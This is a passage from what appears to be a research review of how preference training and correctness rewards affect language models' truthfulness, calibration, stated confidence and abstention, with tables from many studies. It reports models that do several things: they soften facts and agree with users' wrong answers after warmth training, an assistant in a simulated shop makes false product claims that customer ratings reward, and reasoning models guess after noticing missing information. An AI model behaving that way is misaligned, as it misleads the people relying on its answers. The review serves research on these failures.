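| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The average increase was 7.4 points for plain questions, 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above the average for plain questions.

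The researchers checked several other explanations. Warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter responses contained more errors. But after they adjusted for length, warmth still raised the error rate by 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

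The most informative control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Three models trained on these had error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than before the training, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the errors. Prompting the same three models to be warm also tended to reduce accuracy, but by less and not as consistently as training them to be warm.

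The models learned only by imitation, so the result can't be explained by raters' mistakes or an over-optimized reward model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth and avoid disagreement when they write warmly, so a model that learns to write warmly also does more of both. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have changed some of the content while rewriting the messages. The team compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would catch frequent changes but might miss occasional ones.

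Warmth training made these models worse at disagreeing, which complicates the hope, raised by studies of raters, that models could keep people's approval by disagreeing more warmly. But the training examples came from ordinary conversations, and the researchers did not select them to show warm disagreement. They propose training on examples that do, perhaps taken from skilled therapists' responses, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they have tested neither remedy.

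Style seems less likely to explain the false claims in the simulated shop, where the assistant changed what it said about specific features and the customer's satisfaction directly rewarded the change. In Wen's reading task, the effects of style and missing information are harder to separate, because training rewarded persuasive arguments and the model usually lacked the text it needed to find the right answer.

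All the models in these experiments were released in 2024 or earlier. More capable models may answer correctly more often, which would reduce their incentive to bluff, but they may also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

### Feedback that includes the facts

If raters reward falsehoods because they can't see the facts, showing them the facts should help. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and three colleagues delayed the rating until the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the model's advice. For example, if the assistant wrongly told a shopper that a phone supports 5G, the shopper would find out before rating the assistant.

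The researchers compared this method with ordinary RLHF in simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people. With this method, users made decisions that served them better, and their satisfaction stayed high. Some of the benefit carried over to tasks not used in training. Decision quality measures truthfulness only indirectly, but in the shop a false claim is harmful because it leads to a bad purchase.

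This suggests that truthfulness in the shop conflicted with uninformed approval. A single model could both serve customers well and satisfy them if they knew the outcome when they gave their rating. Ordinary RLHF made the model less truthful because it rewarded the model before customers could find out that its claim was false.

The method needs outcomes that someone can simulate reliably. It is easy to check whether a product has a feature, but the effects of career or medical advice may take years to appear and depend on many other factors. *RLHS* acknowledges that processes with many stages would need a more adaptive simulation.

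Rewarding factual correctness directly avoids the need to simulate outcomes, but requires known answers. The correctness reward in Wen's control experiment helped, but it replaced the preference signal, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixture of the two would perform. Giving the reward model the source text keeps the preference signal. In Chandna's replication, the reward model had learned from ordinary Chatbot Arena preferences, and training a language model against it still raised accuracy by 23 points once both models could read the source text.

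## Training experiments: preference and calibration

Researchers often say that RLHF ruins calibration, and many cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. The report plots GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and again after post-training. Each plot groups answers by confidence and shows the share of correct answers in each group, so a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The pretrained model's points were close to the diagonal, while the post-trained model's were clearly further away.

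The two plots cover all of post-training, so they can't show whether human comparisons, example answers or something else caused the change. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the documentation for nine later model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and found no calibration results. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from models that outsiders can train or inspect.

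### What a single temperature can repair

A year before the GPT-4 report, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar loss of calibration in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without post-training, the largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided that they could see the lettered options. After RLHF, models looked badly miscalibrated in what the researchers call a quick experiment, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three separate evaluations.

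Temperature scaling adjusts the raw scores, or logits, that a model computes for each option before turning them into probabilities. If option i has logit z(i), its probability at temperature T is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and a higher T makes them more equal. With two options and T = 2.5, a probability of 99% becomes 86%, 90% becomes 71% and 60% becomes 54%. Developers choose T by trying different values on questions with known answers.

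Dividing every logit by the same number, the temperature, does not change which option has the highest probability, so the model's accuracy stays the same. With two options, it also preserves the ranking of questions by confidence. If a single temperature fixes a model's calibration, training must have largely preserved the ranking of answers and distorted only the scale of the logits.

The shop's damaged-order messages show how RLHF could do this. Training on the careful rater's choices at β = 1 squared the model's odds of a refund, which raised the probability from 0.70 to 0.84. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the new odds and restores the probability to 0.70. At β = 0.1, training raised the original odds to the 11th power, so restoring 0.70 requires a temperature of 11.

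A single temperature can restore calibration on all questions only if training has raised the odds between answers to the same power on every question. This fails if raters favour answers for reasons other than correctness, such as tone, because training can then change which answer ranks first, which rescaling by temperature cannot reverse. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

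### Which stage does the damage?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration after each stage of training and found that instruction tuning generally harmed it, but RLHF did not make it significantly worse. For instruction tuning, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to imitate answers either from Alpaca, which a GPT model had generated from 175 seed tasks, or from volunteers in the OpenAssistant project. The harm was greater with Alpaca and with longer training. For RLHF, they trained the Alpaca version with PPO for three epochs (passes through the data), using a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings.

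But for PPO they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, full fine-tuning visibly harmed calibration, while LoRA limited the damage, often to changes of about 0.001 as training continued. PPO may therefore have looked harmless because LoRA kept the model close to its starting point.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement well. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the post-trained versions both with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. The table gives the expected calibration error of their token probabilities:

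| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. In each family, the larger model lost less calibration, so size alone would predict a smaller loss for GPT-4 than for LLaMA-7B. The measure is also unlikely to explain the difference between them, since Zhu and colleagues used token probabilities and MMLU too. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they don't show how much of the loss came from preference training.

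*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B on the same data using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two methods made calibration worse. For classification questions, DPO's preferred response was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label, so these pairs did not reflect raters' tastes.

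The loss functions may explain this. Supervised fine-tuning on labels minimizes the log score, which is proper, so the best model for the shop's messages assigns a refund a probability of 70%. DPO on the same labels, at the experiment's β of 0.05, has an optimum that multiplies the model's starting odds of a refund by (7/3)^20, or about 23 million. A real run stops far short of this optimum but still moves the model towards certainty.

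This also helps reconcile the result with Zhu and colleagues' finding that imitation caused damage. Labels for uncertain questions show the model how often each answer is right, while Alpaca's fluent replies mostly show it how an assistant writes.

### Reward models that favour high numbers

Preference training can also affect the confidence a model states in words or numbers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while the versions from before that training used more of the scale.

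To find out why, the team attached random confidence ratings to answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The reward models consistently preferred an answer with a rating of 7 to 10 over the same answer with a rating of 0 to 3, even when the test set marked that answer as worse. Preference datasets rarely contain such ratings, so the reward models probably generalized from other patterns in the data, perhaps including raters' slight dislike of hedges.

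Leng and colleagues propose two fixes, neither of which needs correct answers. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on each preferred and rejected answer with a high and a low rating attached. With r for the reward model's score, the added loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The reward model learns to favour high confidence in preferred answers and low confidence in rejected ones.

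The second fix, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the rating from an answer, scores the rest, and compares that score r with a running average m of earlier scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the new reward is

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

An answer that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 at 90% confidence and loses 0.8 at 10% confidence. The signs reverse for an answer that scores 1 below the average.

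On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B gave these results when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The last column is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guesswork:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Right answer more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 20.8% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3% | 0.58 |
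| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6% | 0.58 |

Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE in nine of Leng and colleagues' twelve comparisons for Llama 3 8B, although they write that PPO makes calibration worse. Results for Mistral 7B were mixed, and most differences were small. A model can become more confident and still get a lower ECE if its accuracy rises by more. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average stated confidence equalled their accuracy plus their ECE. On that assumption, average confidence rose from 92.6% to 93.7% with PPO, while accuracy rose by 4.6 points.

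The two fixes brought average confidence closer to accuracy but hardly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C's reward also isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in s, so the best rating is 100% if the answer is expected to score above average and 0% otherwise, never a value in between such as 70%. The trained model evidently stayed well short of that optimum, since an ECE of 4.6% requires its average confidence to be between 72% and 82%.

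A version for DPO did better on this point. Leng and colleagues added the confidence comparisons to DPO's loss and further trained a Mistral 7B model that had already been through DPO. When the model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ECE fell from 42% to 19%, and the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Training on the same answers without the confidence comparisons gave 35% and 0.60. The method made stated confidence more informative on all six datasets, and the model's scores did not fall on two tests of chat quality.

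### Recalibration by further training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried to correct overconfidence in models that had already been trained on preferences. They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. They suggest that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

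Their repair was to fine-tune each model on 3,000 questions from three multiple-choice datasets, scoring only its prediction of the correct letter. They tested it on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and compared it with temperature scaling:

| Model | ECE before | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 62.3% → 64.1% |
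| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 63.3% → 65.1% |

The fine-tuning did not noticeably harm chat quality. GPT-4 chose the repaired model's replies over the original model's between 46% and 62% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues credit the improvement to knowledge of the subject matter. A simpler explanation is that the model was, in effect, trained for calibration on questions similar to the test. The training loss was the log score, which rewards accurate probabilities whether or not the model learns new facts.

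Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that neither method had used, fine-tuning calibrated Olmo and Mistral much better than temperature scaling did, Llama about equally well and Vicuna slightly worse. On the original datasets, temperature scaling did better for all four models when the researchers averaged the calibration error over every option instead of measuring it only for the model's top choice.

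The team deliberately picked poorly calibrated models, so the starting errors of 14% to 20% aren't typical of preference-trained models. They left out Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. They describe Vicuna as a product of RLHF, but according to their appendix, its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. Its 14% error therefore seems to come from imitating those conversations, which supports Zhu and colleagues.

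### Models that can't be recalibrated for free

Xiao and colleagues divide models into two groups by accuracy. The boundary is the highest accuracy a given kind of network can reach with zero calibration error. Below it, a model is "calibratable", meaning that developers can remove its calibration error without losing accuracy. Above it, some error must remain, although the team proves that it need not exceed twice the distance to the boundary. If the boundary were 60%, developers could reduce the calibration error of a model with 65% accuracy to 10 percentage points or less, but not to zero.

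The impossibility follows directly from how they define the boundary, and they don't establish where it lies for any real network. The result also applies only to probabilities the network itself produces. A separate program could report the model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which would bring the ECE for its top choices to zero but wouldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

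To get models above the boundary, the team trained them to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers, and added a penalty for calibration error. Accuracy on the original datasets rose to between 60% and 85%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5% to 10%.

The experiments give only weak evidence of a necessary trade-off. For Llama, Olmo and Mistral, training with the standard penalty gave accuracy three to eight points lower than the same training without a penalty, but barely changed ECE. A penalty nearly twice as strong did reduce ECE, but accuracy fell to between 42% and 49%. These results show that this penalty was a poor way to improve calibration in very accurate models, and a better method might reduce accuracy less.

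All these tests used multiple-choice questions. Open-ended answers are harder to recalibrate because the same answer can take many forms, and Xiao and colleagues leave them to future work.

### Recognizing a wrong answer

Another way to measure overconfidence is to have a model check its own work. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO to prefer correct solutions of GSM8K problems over incorrect ones. They then had it solve 350 test problems and mark each of its answers as pass or fail. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, but the share of wrong answers that the model marked as fail dropped from 67.8% to 44.7%.

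The original model caught 40 of its 59 errors, and the trained model caught 21 of its 47. The drop is probably too large to be chance alone, but the two sets of errors differ, and training may have removed the mistakes that were easiest to notice. The trained model also wrongly rejected fewer of its correct answers (10.2%, down from 13.4%), so it had become more willing to accept its answers, whether right or wrong.

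Training the model to check solutions instead didn't help it catch errors. Wrong rejections fell to 4.3%, but the model still caught only 46.3% of its mistakes. Since it solves most problems correctly, "pass" may have been the right verdict in most of the training examples, which would teach it to accept answers. In both experiments the preferred text was the correct one, so the results are about DPO as an algorithm, not about human preference.

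Part of the problem may be where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models how likely a given answer to a question was to be correct, placing the answer in either the assistant's message or the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on the confidence measure. A general tendency to agree with users would have had the opposite effect.

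This suggests a simple remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. Average ECE was 10 to 26 points lower when the answer was in the user's message than when the same answer was in the assistant's message, and the Brier score also improved. However, the comparison did not include base models, so it doesn't establish that post-training causes the difference.

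### Token probabilities and stated confidence

If preference training mainly distorts token probabilities, asking a model for its confidence might avoid the problem. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues reported that the confidence instruction-tuned models stated was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The result was encouraging because users of commercial chatbots often can't see token probabilities.

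More recent results make this look less general. In the chat format, the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had an average ECE of 22% for token probabilities and 61% for stated percentages. Post-training had worsened the calibration of the stated percentages too, from an average ECE of 39% in the base models.

The gap between 22% and 61% exaggerates the weakness of stated confidence. Token probabilities for the four options must add up to 100%, but the researchers asked for a stated percentage on each option separately. A model that gave 90% for every option would have an ECE of 65%, because only one option in four is right. Asking about each option separately tests whether a model can reject wrong answers it is given, which is harder than rating its own best answer. The results don't refute Tian and colleagues, but they show that asking a model for a number doesn't reliably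 fix poor calibration.

### Which losses were reversible

Researchers have had the most success correcting overconfident token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. In the four models that Xiao and colleagues recalibrated, rescaling with a single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error and fine-tuning removed 65% to 88%, with no loss of accuracy. A developer can also apply the temperature only when computing confidence, which leaves the model's replies to users unchanged. On these tasks, a model can keep the answers people prefer and still provide much better calibrated probabilities.

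Changes in stated confidence were less fully reversible. Changing the reward lowered the average rating to a sensible level, but the ratings became clearly more informative only when Leng and colleagues added confidence comparisons to DPO.

Other losses may need more than a change to the model's confidence scale. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version and finds that the chat model's answers depend more on how a question is worded. A single temperature can't make a model choose the same answer to both wordings of a question. Newer methods adjust the model as well as its confidence scale. For example, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) combines a penalty on overconfidence with a separate objective that preserves the model's ability to tell answers apart.

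## Training experiments: correctness rewards, calibration and abstention

In theory, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones pushes a model towards certainty in its most likely answer. Experimental results seem to conflict, largely because researchers measured different kinds of confidence. Some found extreme overconfidence after correctness training, while others found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models.

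### Certain before training and after

Yaldiz and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 to make simple decisions. The models either answered multiple-choice questions about common sense or labelled prompts as safe or unsafe. For each task, the researchers used 500 examples and compared supervised fine-tuning on the correct label with GRPO, which rewarded right decisions. They took the model's confidence to be the probability of the token that states the decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The table gives accuracy, then ECE:

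| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, 1.7B | 67.5%, 29.9% | 68.6%, 7.4% | 73.7%, 24.4% |
| Common sense, 8B | 80.5%, 16.8% | 81.3%, 6.0% | 83.8%, 14.8% |
| Safety labels, 1.7B | 82.2%, 16.2% | 83.7%, 3.5% | 87.8%, 12.2% |
| Safety labels, 8B | 81.8%, 17.3% | 88.1%, 3.9% | 88.8%, 10.7% |

GRPO was about 3 points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning on average, but most of its decisions had a probability near 100%. Supervised fine-tuning was far better calibrated on these tasks, and it was also better calibrated on two datasets that neither method had trained on.

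The models were already extremely overconfident before correctness training, although the paper's abstract says that this training produces the overconfidence. GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. The smallest model's average confidence on the commonsense questions was 97.4% before GRPO and 98.1% afterwards, compared with 75.9% after supervised fine-tuning, assuming that the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

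Part of the difference in calibration may also come from the written reasoning rather than the reward. The GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, while the fine-tuned models gave the label directly.

### The last token repeats the conclusion

Two further tests suggest that the reasoning text matters a great deal. Yaldiz and colleagues had the original models answer each question 64 times. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the answers gave the decision token a probability above 99%, whether or not the decision was right. GRPO reinforces answers the model already produces, so it had almost no moderately confident answers to reinforce.

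The researchers then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different decision on another question in the same dataset. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again assigning it a probability near 100%. The final token therefore shows which conclusion the reasoning supports, even when the reasoning is about a different question, but not how likely that conclusion is to be right.

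Their remedy gives the decision token its own loss, while GRPO trains the rest of the text. This loss pushes the token's probability towards 100% when the decision is right, and pushes the options towards equal probabilities when it is wrong. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the remedy lowered ECE by 3.1 to 8.4 points, while accuracy rose in eight of the 12 combinations and never fell by more than 2.7 points. Supervised fine-tuning still had a lower ECE than the remedy in nine of the 12.

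The new loss still favours some overconfidence. With two options, a decision that is right with probability q has a target of 100% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. The best probability is the average of these targets:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = (1 + q)/2

A decision with a 70% chance of being right should therefore get a target probability of 85%. Yaldiz and colleagues set the minimum target at equal probabilities because a lower one could make the model state a decision that contradicts its own reasoning.

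### Agreement among sampled answers

A model that reasons can be uncertain even if its final token never is. In the refund shop, 70% of the customers with damaged orders want their money back. Suppose the model argues for a refund in 70% of its samples and for a replacement in the other 30%, and gives its final token a probability of 100% each time. Correctness training then makes it argue for a refund every time:

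| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 58% | 70% |
| Calibration error, using the final token's probability | 42 points | 30 points |
| Calibration error, using the answer's share of samples | 0 points | 30 points |

The same training improves one measure of calibration and badly worsens the other.

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models by sampling several answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Confidence is 1 if all the answers agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings. After correctness training on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, average ECE over four datasets rose from 17.3% to 18.6% for Llama and from 20.1% to 20.6% for Mistral, and fell from 25.9% to 25.8% for Qwen.

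The researchers write that correctness rewards degrade calibration, but the changes are small. On HotpotQA itself, Llama's ECE fell while its accuracy rose from 18.8% to 30.8%. Ma and colleagues, who proved the gradient-conflict proposition, describe a much more serious problem, with correctness training making models excessively confident in wrong answers. They worked on mathematics and code, so the difference may come from the tasks as well as from how confidence was measured.

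### Outcomes that are random by nature

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of laboratory outcomes, which, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, can vary when the experiment is repeated. They used the log score, a proper scoring rule, as the reward instead of plain correctness.

In a simulation, questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes" answer, and a minimal model chose a probability between 1% and 99%. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a particular trait of a cell. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for four training algorithms. PPO and RLOO both subtract a baseline from the reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

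| Algorithm | Simulation | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.9% | 29.2% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| RLOO | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| PPO | 0.5% | 3.8% |

Accuracy was almost the same for all four. In the simulation, GRPO led the model to predict 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category with a true chance below 50%.

The shop shows how the division causes this. Suppose half of a group of samples give a refund a probability of 75% and the other half give it 65%. If the customer wants a refund, 75% earns 0.143 more under the log score. If the customer wants a replacement, it earns 0.336 less. With 70% of customers wanting refunds, these differences almost cancel:

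0.7 × 0.143 − 0.3 × 0.336 ≈ 0

Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The higher prediction then has an advantage of +1 for 70% of customers and −1 for 30%, which averages +0.4. Training therefore favours the higher prediction, although 75% is no closer to the truth than 65%. The same distortion keeps pushing predictions towards certainty as they rise.

Here the algorithm caused the overconfidence, since the reward favoured honest probabilities. Removing the division would not fix overconfidence in ordinary correctness training, because the reward there favours certainty under all four algorithms.

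### Questions that have no answer

Correctness training usually favours a guess over "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this affects refusals. They used PPO to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, and told the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused substantially fewer questions with missing or contradictory information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

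The researchers repeated the training with unanswerable problems in place of 10% of the originals, and rewarded the models for refusing those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the replacements by altering real problems. In a sample that two of the researchers checked, 87% were properly unanswerable. The table compares models trained without and with the replacements:

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable word problems | Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) |
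|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model did not learn to refuse unless at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Larger shares also reduced accuracy more. When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% when none were.

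Refusals also rose on factual questions, from 9% to 99% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of these questions were unanswerable, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well. The result therefore doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions, drawn from 20 datasets. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The paper compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and their abstention was also worse in mathematics and science.

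Those two models learned to reason by imitating other models' solutions, so this result isn't direct evidence about correctness rewards. Tülu 3, whose developers released a version of the model after each training stage, provides more direct evidence. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO generally improved abstention, while the later RLVR stage made it worse. The main exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

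Longer reasoning didn't improve abstention either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its answers became more accurate but its abstention stayed the same or declined. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning and chat models.

### Newer reasoning models

Newer models have shown the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and chat versions of six models, including Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B. The prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while the chat models on average showed the opposite pattern. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 people did on a small set of similar questions.

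The models often mention missing information in their reasoning but answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted these cases separately. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6% after GRPO training on problems that included some with missing premises. The trained model noted the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered at least 18% of the questions it had recognized as incomplete.

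Gu and colleagues got better results by training models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. A model that judged the question unanswerable had to stop. After this training, models abstained in nearly all cases where they had noticed missing information.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalized any reasoning that came after the first sentence that mentioned the gap. This improved abstention and shortened the reasoning by 44%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention when 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 2 points. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the choice of training questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which tested a 3-billion-parameter model, found that training specifically for abstention helped,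 while larger models and models with more reinforcement learning were not consistently better.

These remedies mainly teach a model to recognize questions that can't be answered from the information given, and may not teach it to abstain when an answerable problem is too hard for it. Shi and colleagues gave a refusal on an answerable problem the same zero reward as a wrong answer. In their main method, Gu and colleagues gave such a refusal −1 and a wrong answer 0. With either reward, a model that recognizes a problem as answerable still does best by guessing.

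### Better stated confidence

The most favourable results for reasoning models come from asking them how confident they are. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same families on six datasets. Each model answered a question and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

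The table gives the ECE on two sets of factual questions for three of the pairs:

| Chat model and reasoning model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and R1-Distill-Qwen | 12.9% → 4.2% | 29.7% → 19.5% |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 8.4% → 2.9% | 24.6% → 20.9% |
| EXAONE 3.5 and EXAONE Deep | 13.0% → 10.4% | 30.2% → 28.8% |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA, but it was better calibrated and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. The total of 33 may need correcting, though, because the paper's tables give identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on all six datasets.

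To find out which parts of the reasoning helped calibration, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked for its confidence again. Removing the alternatives it had considered and its changes of direction raised ECE on TriviaQA from 4.2% to 16.1%. Removing only the part where it assessed its own confidence raised ECE to 6.3%. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 10.9%, but the model became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

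Chat models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 15.0% to 2.9%. The benefit therefore depends partly on what a model writes before it states its confidence, and doesn't require further training.

These results don't isolate the effect of a correctness reward, because Yoon and colleagues compared finished models that differ in several training steps, and R1-Distill-Qwen learned by imitating DeepSeek R1. The results do show that a model can reason at length without becoming worse at reporting its confidence. But R1-Distill-Qwen was still overconfident, since it rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

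### Before, during and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, controlled the training more closely. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger teacher model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

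The confidence score is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. It doesn't estimate the chance that an answer is correct, so the experiment tests only whether correct answers tend to get higher scores, not whether the model is overconfident.

Before the reasoning began, they tested whether the score was higher for problems the model would solve by majority vote over many samples. After the reasoning, they tested whether voting only among the most confident 10% of solutions improved accuracy. The table averages the results over four mathematics tests, and 0.5 in the first column is chance:

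| Training | Solved problem scores higher than unsolved one | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

On-policy distillation gave the most useful score before reasoning, and reinforcement learning gave the most useful one afterwards. The reinforcement-learning model's 0.32 before reasoning is well below chance, so it tended to give higher scores to problems it would fail. Reversing its score would give 0.68, slightly better than distillation, so the score did carry information about which problems the model would solve.

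Of the scores produced during reasoning, those from the supervised fine-tuning model were the most useful for abandoning bad solutions early. Using them to cut total tokens to 30% of the original raised that model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 18.8% to 26.9%. The reinforcement-learning model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.1% with half the tokens, but was only 22.9% with 30%. The reinforcement-learning model gave right and wrong solutions similar scores until after it had committed to an approach. With distillation, wrong solutions eventually scored higher than right ones.

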